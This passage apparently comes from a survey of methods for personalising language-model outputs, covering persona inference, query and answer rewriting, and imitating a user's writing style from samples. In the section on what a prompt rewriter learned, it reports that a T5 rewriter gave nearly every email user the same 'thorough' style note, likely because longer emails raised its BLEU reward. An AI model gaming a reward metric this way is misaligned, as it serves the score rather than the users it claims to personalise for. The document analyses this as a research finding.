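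For the main test, the team built PLUME, a benchmark of summaries and emails, because they found faults in the benchmark used for CIPHER. Several of the earlier benchmark's preferences, such as "clear", described what models do anyway, and words like "short" and "brief" appeared in most of the preference sets for summaries. PLUME uses more distinctive preferences, such as writing in the style of a tweet or being sharply critical. GPT-4o simulates the users and provides five samples for each. An LLM judge then scores how well the model's text shows each of the user's true preferences, again from −2 to +2. The table shows average results across four models.

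| Information about the user in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| CIPHER's description | 0.14 |
| Description from one inference step, using PROSE's prompts | 0.74 |
| PROSE's description | 1.07 |
| The user's writing samples | 1.37 |
| PROSE's description and the samples | 1.49 |
| The true preferences | 1.83 |

The paper reports a 33% improvement over CIPHER, measured as a share of the gap between the scores with no information and with the true preferences: (1.07 − 0.14) / (1.83 + 1.00) = 0.33. Almost two-thirds of that improvement came from better-worded prompts, since a version equivalent to CIPHER but with PROSE's prompts scored 0.74. Most of the rest came from refinement, since PROSE without its third step still scored 1.02.

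The samples themselves worked better than PROSE's description on average, although PROSE did slightly better with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models. Samples conveyed an overall format, such as a tweet, better than descriptions did but conveyed tone less well, which may be why combining the two helped.

PROSE's descriptions were hardly closer to the true preferences than CIPHER's. On a separate similarity scale, they scored 1.49 against 1.46 for the better version of CIPHER, while the true preferences scored 3.87. So a persona can steer a model's writing fairly well but still give the user an incomplete account of what the system has inferred.

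Sixteen people also compared the texts, and they preferred PROSE with samples to samples alone in 69.4% of comparisons and to CIPHER in 91.8%. However, the texts followed the simulated users' preferences, not the participants' own. Because of the refinement, PROSE used about six times as many tokens as the version with one inference step. Once written, the description takes up about a tenth as many prompt tokens as the samples.

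### SynthesizeMe: checking a persona against other choices

SynthesizeMe uses choices made by real people. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built it to help a model predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It turns a user's preference pairs into a prompt in three steps:

1. The model sees some of the user's pairs without being told the choices. It guesses which answer the user preferred and explains why. SynthesizeMe keeps the explanations that led to correct guesses, tries this with ten random selections of pairs, and retains the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user.
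2. The model writes a persona from those explanations.
3. With the persona in the prompt, SynthesizeMe repeats the search to find the most useful pairs to include as examples. The final prompt contains the persona and these examples.

The check against other choices matters because a model can guess correctly for the wrong reason. "She likes short answers" correctly predicts that Mara will choose the short bean recipe over the long chicken one. That explanation fails the check only if her other choices include a case like the one where she preferred a long bean recipe to a short chicken one. Many users have too few pairs to provide such a case. The median was 7 pairs per user among the 131 users from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, and 22 among the 723 from PRISM, a dataset with many conversations about values and controversial subjects.

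The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B predicted the preferred answer. Random guessing would score 50%. The task is hard partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five automatic judges strongly disagreed.

| Personal information in the prompt | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

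The margin of error is about four points for Chatbot Arena and just over one for PRISM. With this model, the persona alone didn't help, and adding it to the examples was no better than using the examples alone. The persona looked more useful with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 53.7% to 57.4% with a persona, and to 59.2% when the 70B model had improved the instructions for writing it. Adding examples raised accuracy to 61.6%.

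Ryan and colleagues also checked whether the personas described the right people. PRISM's participants had written a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini compared each persona with its own user's statement and with a randomly chosen user's. It judged 56.1% of the 70B model's personas a strong match for their own user's statement, and about 47% a match for the random user's. The personas contained some information specific to their users, but much of their content would have suited somebody else. Common themes among the Chatbot Arena personas included analytical depth and structured information, which many people want from a chatbot.

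### AlignXAda: rewriting a persona for the task

A service that handles many kinds of request may want one general persona, but most of it will be irrelevant to any particular task. AlignXAda, from Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the general persona in storage and writes a shorter version for each task, such as professional emails or product ratings. If p is the general persona, r the written instructions for the task and R a frozen model that applies them, then

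p′ = R(p, r)

y = M(join(x, p′))

For recipe requests, the instructions r might be to keep diet, allergies and cooking time, and to leave out work unless it affects meals. AlignXAda finds these instructions by trial and error, without changing any model's weights. It starts with general instructions and applies them to 20 examples, each with a persona, a request and the correct response. The answering model responds using the shortened personas, and the system scores its responses and summarises the failures in words. Another model uses this feedback to revise the instructions. After five revisions, AlignXAda keeps the version with the highest average score on a separate set of examples.

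Liu and colleagues tested AlignXAda on 13 tasks with three answering models. Compared with the full general persona, it improved results in 33 of the 39 combinations, with an average gain of 3.82 points across all 39, and the rewritten personas used 22.8% of the original tokens. Selecting a similar amount of text from the persona by keyword search lowered the average by 3.46 points, perhaps because it missed relevant preferences that shared few words with the task.

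The average gain was 7.00 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 2.27 for Qwen3-8B and 2.19 for GPT-5-mini. On professional emails, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 59.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but fell slightly with the other two.

The test data also made the general personas unusually cluttered. Liu and colleagues paired each simulated user from PersonaMem-v2 with a compatible user from MemoryCD, a benchmark of item rankings, ratings and reviews, and wrote one persona for both. When they tested the two benchmarks separately, the average gains were 1.30 and 1.69 points, and the rewritten personas kept 40.8% and 48.0% of the tokens. AlignXAda therefore still helped when the histories were more coherent, but it helped less.

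An audit on PersonaMem-v2 traced where information was lost. The general personas supported 97.5% of the claims in the rewritten ones, so AlignXAda rarely invented anything. But the general personas contained only 34.0% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and the rewritten ones contained 30.2%. Most of the loss happened when Gemini 2.5 Pro first summarised the history, much as the summary in Hayashi and Shin's example left out the skincare. Rewriting the persona later can't recover such details, so the system still needs access to the original records.

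### CoPersona: borrowing from similar users

Sometimes the original records don't contain the information either. Mara's reviews of cookbooks might show that she values quick recipes but not how she writes about a book she dislikes. *CoPersona* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fills such gaps using other people's records.

One method first divides personas into a few facets, which a language model identifies by comparing groups of users and naming how they differ. For book reviews, the facets were engagement level, genre preference, critical tone, review length and diversity of themes. The model then summarises each user on each facet, includes at most two short quotations where available, and labels the evidence as none, weak, moderate or strong. In the book data, 97.5% of the cases had at least one facet without strong evidence.

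CoPersona then looks for similar users facet by facet, giving less weight to poorly supported summaries. If Mara resembles certain reviewers in the facets that her records do cover, their negative reviews can suggest how she might write one. This method is more selective than adding a similar-looking record from any user, an approach that made results worse on most of the LaMP tasks in the 2024 comparison.

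The borrowed information reaches the answering model in two ways. One is text in the prompt, consisting of the similar users' facet summaries and quotations. The other is a set of numerical inputs that CoPersona calculates from the user's own facets and those of similar users. Leaving out some trained transformations, the calculation for one facet is

combined = γ × own + (1 − γ) × average of similar users

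where γ is between 0 and 1 and rises with the strength of the user's own evidence. With γ = 0.2 for critical tone, Mara's own records would supply a fifth of the mixture and the other reviewers the remaining four-fifths.

In tests on real Amazon reviews, the model had to write a review as the user would. For books, CoPersona reached a ROUGE-1 score of 0.395, compared with 0.362 for the strongest competing method and 0.315 for retrieving the user's own reviews. But for musical instruments, where users had few reviews, CoPersona and retrieval both scored 0.245.

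CoPersona is only partly a prompting method, since Zhang and colleagues trained the component that produces the numerical inputs and also fine-tuned the language model. For books, removing the trained component lowered the full system's score from 0.395 to 0.367, and removing the similar users' text lowered it to 0.382. Both comparisons kept the same training setup, so they don't show how much the text would help a frozen model. A much simpler change, using the user's most recent reviews instead of the best keyword matches, raised the full system's score to 0.406.

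## Rewriting the user's request

Query rewriting changes the user's request itself, or edits the personal context that goes with it, whereas a persona only adds text beside the request. A good rewrite suits the system that receives it. If Mara asks for dinner ideas, the rewriter can send an answering model a full instruction, such as "Suggest five vegetarian main courses, names only". A search engine compares the query with documents, so the rewrite should use words that a useful page would contain, perhaps "vegetarian dinner party mains", and leave out "names only". If Mara then types "friends at dinner" to get a picture for her invitation, the image generator needs a visual description, so the rewriter could add the watercolour style and warm light that she has asked for before.

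Mistakes in rewriting are also easier to repair in a search engine, which can run the original query alongside the rewritten one and merge the results. An answering model usually writes a single answer, so a wrong guess in the rewritten request affects all of it.

### Training a rewriter for an answering model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Personalized Text Generation*, trained a prompt rewriter for PaLM 2, a long-outdated Google model. PaLM 2 had to finish an email, an Amazon book review or a Reddit comment as its author would, given the opening words and some of the author's past documents. The prompt also described those documents with a summary made of sentences copied from them, a list of keywords, and notes on the author's writing style.

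The rewriter was T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters. It edited the summary, the keywords and the style notes, and left everything else in the prompt unchanged. Nobody knows the ideal prompt for a given document, so the training relied on trial and error:

1. For each document in the training data, software shuffles the summary sentences, keywords and style notes and deletes up to half of each. Four versions of each part give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, or 65 prompts with the original.
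2. PaLM 2 writes a document from every prompt. BLEU, a word-overlap score from 0 to 100, compares each result with what the author really wrote and so identifies the best prompt.
3. In supervised learning, T5 practises turning the other versions into the best one.
4. In reinforcement learning, T5 writes its own versions and PaLM 2 writes a document from each. The BLEU score serves as the reward. T5 can now add words that were not in the original prompt.

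The table shows the BLEU scores for users who were not in the training data.

| Prompt | Email | Amazon reviews | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.59 | 5.00 | 13.13 |
| Rewritten after supervised learning only | 9.87 | 5.14 | 13.22 |
| Rewritten after reinforcement learning only | 8.62 | 3.53 | 9.62 |
| Rewritten after both | 13.18 | 13.07 | 20.59 |

Supervised learning alone hardly helped. The best shuffled prompts scored far higher than the originals (15.72 on Amazon reviews, for example), but software had selected them using the finished document. T5 had only the opening words and could seldom predict the author's keywords from them, so it changed the prompts very little.

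Reinforcement learning alone made the prompts worse. T5 could choose from the whole vocabulary but had no guidance on what a useful prompt looked like, so it produced strings of meaningless symbols. Supervised learning gave it a sensible starting point, which did not have to be very good. When Li and colleagues used 4 shuffled versions instead of 64, the final scores were about the same.

### What the rewriter learned

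The trained rewriter deleted the summary from the prompts in all three datasets. The summaries mixed relevant sentences with irrelevant ones, and PaLM 2 tended to use both. In one example, a reviewer had started writing about a fantasy novel by Jessica Drake. The summary contained praise for another author, Jasmine Walt, and PaLM 2 continued the review with "Walts writing is beautiful". After the rewriter removed the summary, PaLM 2 no longer mentioned Walt, but it treated "Drakes" as the dragons in the story. The new version shared more words with the real review, although it was still wrong about the book.

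The rewriter also changed the keywords. It copied topic words from the request, such as "baseball" for a review of a baseball book, and repeated important ones, so that "dragon" appeared twice in the prompt for the fantasy novel. It removed less relevant words and put the rest in the order they were likely to appear in the text. It also added some words that a particular author used often, such as "totally" or "literally".

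The style notes are the clearest evidence that the rewriter was not always personalising. For almost every email user, it replaced the notes with the same sentence: "the author is thorough, and they make the changes they have". The second half makes little sense, but Li and colleagues suggest that "thorough" led PaLM 2 to write long, detailed emails. The emails were the longest documents in the study, averaging more than 3,600 characters. BLEU penalises texts shorter than the original, so a note that made every user's emails longer could have raised the reward even if it didn't describe how any of them wrote.

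For Amazon reviews, the rewriter removed the style notes altogether. For Reddit, it tended to delete descriptions of style, such as "sarcastic", and keep interests, such as "likes whiskey".

The rewriter was cautious and sometimes deleted useful information. One reviewer was describing a book that had helped them during a period of despair. The rewriter deleted the keywords "meaning" and "guidance", and PaLM 2 wrote a bland review that missed what the book had meant to the reviewer. Li and colleagues found that deleting useful information was the main way rewriting made results worse.

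### How much of the gain was personal

Some of these edits are simple enough to make without a rewriter. Li and colleagues removed parts of the original prompts by hand, making the same change for every user. All of these prompts still included the author's past documents.

| Descriptions left in the prompt | Email | Amazon reviews | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| Keywords | 10.38 | 12.09 | 15.80 |
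| Keywords and the author's own style notes | 9.63 | 10.29 | 16.03 |
| Keywords and the shared note about thoroughness | 12.14 | – | – |
| Rewriter's version | 13.18 | 13.07 | 20.59 |

On Amazon reviews, keeping only the keywords raised the score from 5.00 to 12.09, which is 88% of the rewriter's improvement. For emails, adding each author's own style notes to the keywords lowered the score, while adding a note that was the same for everyone raised it. The keywords and this shared note together gave 71% of the rewriter's improvement.

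These figures suggest that most of the gain on emails and reviews came from general improvements to the prompt, although the experiment was not designed to settle this. On Reddit, the best simple edit gave only 39% of the improvement, so a larger share may have come from edits that depend on the user, but those edits could equally depend on the topic.

The keywords taken from the author's own documents clearly helped, but it is also hard to tell whether they helped by reflecting the author or by matching the subject. The system chose them for their relevance to the new document, and "dragon" is a useful keyword for a review of a dragon novel whoever writes it. Separating the two effects would have required a comparison with keywords from other people's documents on the same subject, like the one Wu and colleagues made with whole records.

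A rewriter that mainly removes irrelevant sentences would also probably help the strongest current models less than it helped PaLM 2 in 2023. Deleting the summary helped because PaLM 2 could not ignore such sentences, and the HorizonBench results suggest that these newer models are better at ignoring them.

### Rewriting prompts for images

Rewriting can add more detail to prompts for image generators, because people often name an object and leave out the style, lighting and setting. For *Tailored Visions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected about 300,000 prompts from 3,115 users of an image website. Their system retrieves the user's three most similar past prompts, and ChatGPT then rewrites the new prompt to match the user's preferences while keeping its main objects. When one user entered "Hobbit homes", the system found earlier prompts that named the Japanese animators Makoto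 Shinkai and Hayao Miyazaki. It added their names to the new prompt, along with a hillside village and soft light.

To test the method, Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT shorten two real prompts from each user to the main object or scene. The rewriter then had to restore the missing details. The table compares the results with the user's full prompt and with the image that prompt had produced. Higher scores mean greater similarity.

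| Prompt | Similarity to the user's image | Word overlap with the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened | 0.627 | 0.327 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT without the history | 0.591 | 0.208 |
| Rewritten with the history | 0.649 | 0.414 |
| Rewritten with the history and a worked example | 0.680 | 0.469 |

The version without the history is a useful control that Li and colleagues' study lacked. It added plenty of detail, but not the detail the user had chosen, and the images became less like the user's own. The past prompts therefore gave ChatGPT information that it could not get from general knowledge of what makes a good image prompt.

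The size of the benefit is less certain. Chen and colleagues chose the test prompts at random instead of taking the latest ones, so a user's "history" could include prompts written after the test prompt. People often try several versions of a prompt, and a later version would reveal much of the answer.

In a live test on prompts that users typed, the website randomly used either the original prompt or a personalised version, without telling the user which. Across 905 images made by 247 users, personalised prompts led to a 17.1% increase in saved images. The test did not compare personalised rewriting with general rewriting, so some of the increase may have come from richer descriptions, which can make an image more attractive even if they do not reflect the user's taste.

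### Expanding a search of the user's own records

In search, a rewriter often adds text to the query instead of replacing it, a technique called query expansion. One common method, HyDE, has a language model write a hypothetical answer and searches for documents that resemble it. The answer can help even if it contains factual errors, provided it uses the same kind of language as the documents.

This works less well when the documents are one person's records. If Mara asks an assistant "How would you describe my diet?", a model that knows nothing about her might write about organic vegetables and balanced meals, but her records contain "I don't eat meat or fish" and a mention of a tin of chickpeas.

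Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Personalize Before Retrieve*, developed PBR to adapt the expansion to the user. PBR first retrieves five past messages that resemble the query. A language model reads them and writes five new messages in the user's style, as well as a short piece of reasoning about what the user might mean. PBR also calculates an "anchor", an average of all the user's records that gives more weight to those with many similar neighbours. PBR combines all of these with the query by adding up the retriever's lists of numbers:

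q* = q + a + w₁f + w₂r

Here q is the original query, a the anchor, f the average of the five imitated messages and r the reasoning. The weight w₁ is

w₁ = 1 + cos((q + a)/2, f)

where cos measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. The imitated messages therefore count for more if they resemble the query and the user's usual subjects. The formula for w₂ is the same, with r in place of f.

Zhang and colleagues tested PBR on PersonaBench, which has artificial private records for six users and about 50 questions for each. The table shows how many of the relevant records appeared among the first five results, averaged over three retrievers.

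| Search query | Relevant records found |
|---|---|
| Original query | 40.0% |
| HyDE | 34.4% |
| ThinkQE, the best of the general methods | 41.0% |
| PBR | 45.3% |
| PBR without the anchor | 43.9% |
| PBR without the imitated messages and reasoning | 30.1% |

Four of the five general methods did worse than the original query and, more surprisingly, so did the anchor by itself. Moving a question towards the subjects a user talks about most can move it away from what the user is asking. If most of Mara's messages are about her hospital shifts, the anchor will move a question about her diet towards that subject. In the full method, the imitated messages and reasoning compensate for this because they respond to the particular question.

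The results cover only six users, so they are little evidence of how much the benefit varies between people. PBR also beat the other methods on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long conversations, but usually by a smaller margin.

### Deciding whether to personalise a search

Some requests need no personal information. *Adaptive Personalized Conversational Information Retrieval* (Mo, Hui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of planning a trip to Egypt. The answer to "Do I need a visa?" depends on the user's citizenship, but a comparison of visa prices does not. The paper also describes Anne, who wants to buy Egyptian souvenirs for her mother, a collector of antique crystal and porcelain. Adding "antique porcelain" to the search could bring up old Egyptian porcelain, which is not a typical souvenir, and hide more useful suggestions.

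Their system, APCIR, asks GPT-4o whether a question needs full, partial or no personalisation. GPT-4o also writes several versions of the query. APCIR searches with three of them and gives each document d a combined score:

score(d) = w₁s₁(d) + w₂s₂(d) + w₃s₃(d)

The score s₁ comes from a query written without the user's profile, s₂ from that query with a draft answer added, and s₃ from a personalised query with its own draft answer. The weights sum to one and depend on the level GPT-4o chose. If the question needs no personalisation, another general query replaces the personalised one.

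Mo and colleagues tested APCIR on two sets of conversations in which each user had a written profile. They also removed the personal details from the personalised queries by hand to see whether those details helped. The scores measure the quality of the first three results on a scale from 0 to 100.

| How the system used the query | 2023 conversations | 2024 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with personal details | 23.4 | 40.6 |
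| Alone, without personal details | 24.1 | 42.4 |
| Combined with general queries, with personal details | 31.1 | 50.8 |
| Combined with general queries, without personal details | 29.3 | 49.4 |

Adding personal details to the query made the search slightly worse when the system used only that query, and slightly better when the query was combined with general ones. Most of the improvement came from combining several queries, which helped even without the personal details.

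The choice between partial and full personalisation may matter less than the design suggests. Mo and colleagues chose the weights separately on each dataset. On one, the personalised query received a weight of 0.45 for partial personalisation and 0.55 for full. On the other, the weights were 0.36 and 0.37, so the two levels were almost identical in practice.

GPT-4o and human annotators also differed on which questions needed personal information. In the 2023 conversations, annotators thought 113 questions needed none, but GPT-4o gave the same label to fewer than half of them. The annotators were not necessarily right, because in an earlier experiment, giving the rewriter only the profile facts they had marked as relevant did not improve the search.

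### Drift from what the user wanted

A rewrite can fit the user's history but fail to reflect what the user is asking for. *WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this intent drift and distinguishes it from hallucination, where the rewriter adds something that neither the history nor the request supports.

Suppose Mara searches for "dinner for colleagues". She once asked for meals she could cook in ten minutes before a night shift. Rewriting her search as "ten-minute dinner for colleagues" would be drift, because the change is based on her history but she may be happy to spend all Friday afternoon cooking this time. "Gluten-free dinner for colleagues" would be a hallucination, since nothing suggests that anyone avoids gluten. "Vegetarian dinner for colleagues" might also be drift, since she hasn't said what she plans to serve.

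Ren and colleagues work on video search in the Chinese app WeChat. One user searched for "crepe cake". The user's recent history showed an interest in videos of people eating cake, while older records included recipe videos. Rewriting the query as "crepe cake eating videos" would have matched the user's current interest, whereas "how to make crepe cake" would have turned it into a search for recipes.

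Drift can result from the way a developer trains the rewriter. If the reward depends on how much people watch afterwards, the rewriter can learn to steer searches towards engaging videos instead of the ones that people were looking for. WeFair uses viewing data in only part of its training, which has three stages:

1. The rewriter learns from examples, including cases where a user got no useful result, typed a different query and then watched a video for more than ten seconds. The second query shows what the user had meant by the first. Other examples teach the rewriter to leave a clear query alone.
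2. It learns to prefer rewrites that find videos which the user went on to watch.
3. It receives a reward only for reproducing the user's own second query exactly, or for correctly leaving the original unchanged.

The last stage is deliberately strict and gives no credit for a plausible rewrite that changes the subject, or even for a good rewrite in different words. On a test set of 19,696 searches, the rewriter correctly left alone 25.5% of clear queries after the first stage, 22.8% after the second and 53.4% after the third. In a version without the second stage, this share fell from 55.4% to 15.9% when Ren and colleagues added a viewing-based reward to the strict one.

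The next table compares WeFair with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model that reasons before it answers, and with two other rewriters that the team trained on the same data as WeFair. An LLM judge that could see what the user did next assessed the rewrites. The first three columns of figures cover only queries that needed rewriting.

| Rewriter | Matched the user's need | Drift | Hallucination | Clear queries left alone |
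|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeWrite-2B | 68.6% | 16.5% | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| AWHCP-8B | 71.6% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| WeFair-2B | 84.0% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 54.0% |

WeFair cut drift to about a third of WeWrite's level and found the right rewrite more often. Gemini drifted slightly less than WeFair but missed more of the queries that needed help. It also generated an average of 475 tokens per query, compared with about eight for WeFair, which makes it impractical for a search that has to respond immediately.

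The last column shows that over-rewriting, or changing queries that should be left alone, remains common. Even WeFair rewrote almost half of the clear queries. The drift rates in the table exclude these cases and so leave out some of the possible harm.

WeChat limits the damage by searching with both the original and rewritten queries and ranking videos by their relevance to both. If the rewriter assigns more than a 6% probability to leaving the query unchanged, only the original affects the relevance score.

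In a ten-day live test against WeWrite, the previous rewriter, WeFair increased clicks by 2.95% and reduced the rate at which people retyped their queries by 2.35%. Part of this gain came from an extra search method introduced along with WeFair; without it, clicks rose by 1.95% and retyping fell by 1.63%. Because the test compared two rewriters, it does not show whether rewriting was better than leaving every query alone.

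Two cases show how rewriting can help or hurt a search. One user typed "anggwe" after reading about materials science. WeFair changed this to "angew", short for the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie*, and returned research videos, where the older system had shown electric bicycles made by Engwe. Another user typed "education account", hoping to return to the account of a particular city's education bureau. WeFair rewrote this as "Education Bureau video account" but left out the city. The older system's first two results were videos from the right account, but none of WeFair's first six were. The added words were relevant, but they shifted the search towards education bureaus in general.

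Drift also occurs when no personal information is involved. V, Rathee and Anand (2026), in *When More Reformulations Hurt*, studied systems that search with many versions of one query. With a standard rewriting method, the first few versions helped find more relevant documents, but further ones brought in so much irrelevant material that the results got worse. Their system, ReformIR, has a stronger model compare a limited number of the documents with the original query. It then gives more weight to the versions that found good documents and less to the others. A personalised search could use the same check, because the check does not depend on whether a misleading word came from the user's history or from the model.

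### Rewriting the answer instead

A system can avoid drift in the request by leaving the request alone and rewriting the finished answer. In *Reflective Personalization Optimization*, the frozen model M first produces an ordinary draft, and a second model F adapts it using relevant records H from the user's history:

draft = M(x)

y = F(x, draft, H)

The system searches the history using both the request and the draft. The draft can supply useful search terms, for example if it names dishes that Mara has mentioned before.

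The second model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned first from worked examples in which GPT-4.1-mini explained how to turn a generic answer into the user's real one, and then from reinforcement learning with the benchmark's scores as rewards. On LaMP's film-tagging task, with users not in the training data, this method chose the right tag 35.5% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini scored 21.4% without the history and 28.2% with retrieved records in the prompt.

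The second model was trained on these tasks and the frozen model was not, so the comparison does not show that rewriting afterwards is better in itself. In a separate set of tests on the same task, most of the gain over using retrieved records came from training. Accuracy was 21.3% with retrieved records and 25.6% with rewriting by an untrained Qwen. It rose to 37.6% after Qwen was trained on the worked examples, and to 40.3% with reinforcement learning.

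The paper argues that separating the two steps preserves the answer's content while changing its style. But for film tags and star ratings, the tag or rating is the whole answer, so the second model can only keep it or replace it. Changing the model that wrote the draft hardly affected the results, with film-tagging accuracy between 46.5% and 46.9% for three models. The second model may work well with any good draft, as the paper concludes, or it may make little use of the draft.

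Rewriting the answer would work well for Mara if the draft were too long, but less well if it suggested roast chicken, because the second model would have to think of new dishes and would need to know a lot about cooking. The main experiments measure how closely the results match what users wrote or chose, but not whether rewriting preserves the facts in a longer answer.

### Rewriting prompts to test models

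Researchers can also rewrite requests in a user's voice to find out which model suits that user. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people, mostly technical users, and found that 82% had informally compared models by trying their own tasks on them. The researchers then automated this kind of comparison for programming problems. A language model turns a short description of a user, such as a beginner learning Python, into a profile and rewrites standard test problems to fit it. An LLM judge with the same profile then compares two models' answers.

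Personalising the problems could reverse which model was preferred. In the comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o for a beginner, the model that won 9% of comparisons on the original problems won 94% on the personalised ones. It won 8% on problems reworded without personal information, so rewording alone does not explain the reversal. For an advanced programmer, the same model was preferred on both the original and personalised problems, though its share of wins fell from 88% to 82%.

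Rewriting a request can change which answer is best, even when the change seems to affect only the presentation. If a rewriter treats Mara as a beginner cook, it may turn her request for a recipe into a request for a lesson. A model that explains every step would then look better than one that gives her the short list she wanted.

The experiment used invented profiles, and the judge's standards came from the same profile as the rewritten problem. If the profile asks for simple explanations, the new problem can request them and the judge can reward them. GPT-5.1 also rewrote some of the problems, competed in two of the four pairings and judged some of the comparisons. The results show how strongly a description of the user can affect a test, but they do not establish which model a real beginner would prefer.

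## Showing the model samples of the user's writing

When a prompt contains samples of the user's writing, the model has to infer the style from them. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and a zero-shot prompt contains no samples. If t₁ to t₅ are five samples and s is a summary of what the new text should say, then

y = M(join(t₁, …, t₅, s))

For Mara, the samples could be five old emails and the summary could be "invites colleagues to dinner on Friday at seven". The summary fixes the content, so we can test mainly whether the model words it as she would.

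### A test with 400 authors

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on writing by 400 people: 50 journalists, 150 employees of the energy company Enron (whose emails became public after its collapse), 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. Earlier studies had mostly used celebrities and famous writers, whose style a model may already have learned in training.

GPT-4.1 summarised texts that these people had written. Six models then wrote each text again from its summary and five randomly chosen samples by the same author. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each produced more than 40,000 texts, and the first four also wrote versions from the summary alone.

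Wang and colleagues used four measures:

- Authorship attribution: a classifier that has learned from real texts by everyone in the genre ranks the possible authors of the new text. The imitation succeeds if the right person is among the top five.
- Authorship verification: another classifier compares the new text with the original and decides whether the same person wrote both.
- Distance from a style profile: software counts features such as word types and punctuation, and measures how far the new text is from the author's usual values.
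- AI-text detection: GPTZero, a commercial detector, decides whether a person or a model wrote the text.

The third measure takes into account how much each author varies. For a single feature, the distance is

D = |x − μ| / σ

where x is the value in the new text, μ is the author's average and σ is the author's standard deviation. If Mara's emails average eight words per sentence with a standard deviation of two, an email averaging 14 words is three units away. For someone with the same average but a standard deviation of six, it is only one unit away. The version in the study (the Mahalanobis distance) combines many features and allows for correlations between them.

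The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, first without samples and then with five. The last column shows how often the attribution classifier recognised the authors' real texts.

| Genre | Attribution, top five | Verification | Passed as human | Attribution of real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 88% → 92% | 94% → 97% | 0% → 20% | 95% |
| Emails | 29% → 60% | 86% → 96% | 2% → 54% | 80% |
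| Reddit posts | 19% → 36% | 53% → 66% | 1% → 21% | 90% |
| Blogs | 20% → 44% | 10% → 21% | 1% → 19% | 96% |

Five samples also brought the generated texts closer to the authors' style profiles, though not as close as the authors' real texts. The main exceptions to the improvement were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on AI detection, where GPTZero identified almost all of their news articles as machine-written, with or without samples. Wang and colleagues suspect it may be particularly good at detecting text from GPT models.

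With five samples, the six models' verification scores were 95% to 97% for news and emails, 50% to 66% for Reddit, and 17% to 21% for blogs. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in structured genres but struggle with informal ones.

### How the subject gives the author away

The high scores for news are weak evidence of imitation, because they were nearly as high when the model had seen none of the journalist's work. Attribution was 88% without samples, whereas picking five of the 50 journalists at random would include the right one 10% of the time. Journalists tend to cover different subjects, and the summary reveals the subject. If only one of the 50 writes about copper mining, a classifier can attribute an article about copper to that person however the model words it.

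Verification has a similar problem because the classifier compares the new text with the original that the summary came from, so the two texts always share their content. Without samples, the four models scored 93% to 94% on news and 85% to 86% on emails. Comparisons between genres are also uncertain because each genre had its own classifiers, which may have relied on subject matter to different degrees.

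Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, removed content as a clue to authorship by having GPT-4o rewrite the same source text in the style of every target author in a genre. They used emails (again from Enron), text messages and tweets, and checked the results with six established verification methods, three of which also masked words that reveal the topic.

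The methods rejected most of the imitations in all three genres. The evidence against the imitations was weakest for emails, but it still usually indicated a different author. Much of the 96% for emails in the earlier study therefore probably came from shared content. Elaborate prompts, including one that had GPT-4o draft several plans and vote on them, worked no better overall than a single sentence of instructions.

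Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's imitations generally used a more varied vocabulary than the real texts. People tend to repeat their favourite words and phrases. If Mara ends every invitation with "Bring nothing", a model that varies the phrase will sound less like her.

### How many samples, and which ones

Wang and colleagues also varied the number and choice of samples, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on smaller sets of texts. Going from two samples to ten made little difference on any of the four measures, but the choice of samples mattered more. The table shows top-five attribution, averaged over the three models.

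| Samples in the prompt | News | Emails | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 89.7% | 69.3% | 35.4% | 43.9% |
| Five on the same topic as the new text | 81.1% | 36.0% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| Five of similar length to the new text | 90.2% | 71.4% | 35.6% | 43.0% |
| Five at random, plus the opening of the original | 87.7% | 60.5% | 36.8% | 38.7% |

Samples on the same topic roughly halved attribution in every genre except news. Wang and colleagues suggest that texts on one topic show too little of an author's stylistic range, but the distance measure doesn't support this explanation well. With random samples, 72.1% of the emails were closer to the right author's style profile than to anyone else's, compared with 70.0% with same-topic samples. In the other genres, this figure changed by less than three percentage points. Another possibility is that random samples mention more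 of the people and subjects an author usually writes about, which then appear in the new text and help the classifier.

Matching the length had mixed effects. The share of Reddit posts that passed as human rose from 10.9% to 51.5%, but the share of emails fell from 36.8% to 23.7%, and in every genre fewer texts were closest to the right style profile. Including the opening of the original (up to 50 words) made the rest of the text more likely to pass as human in all four genres. A user could provide such an opening by writing the first sentence or two.

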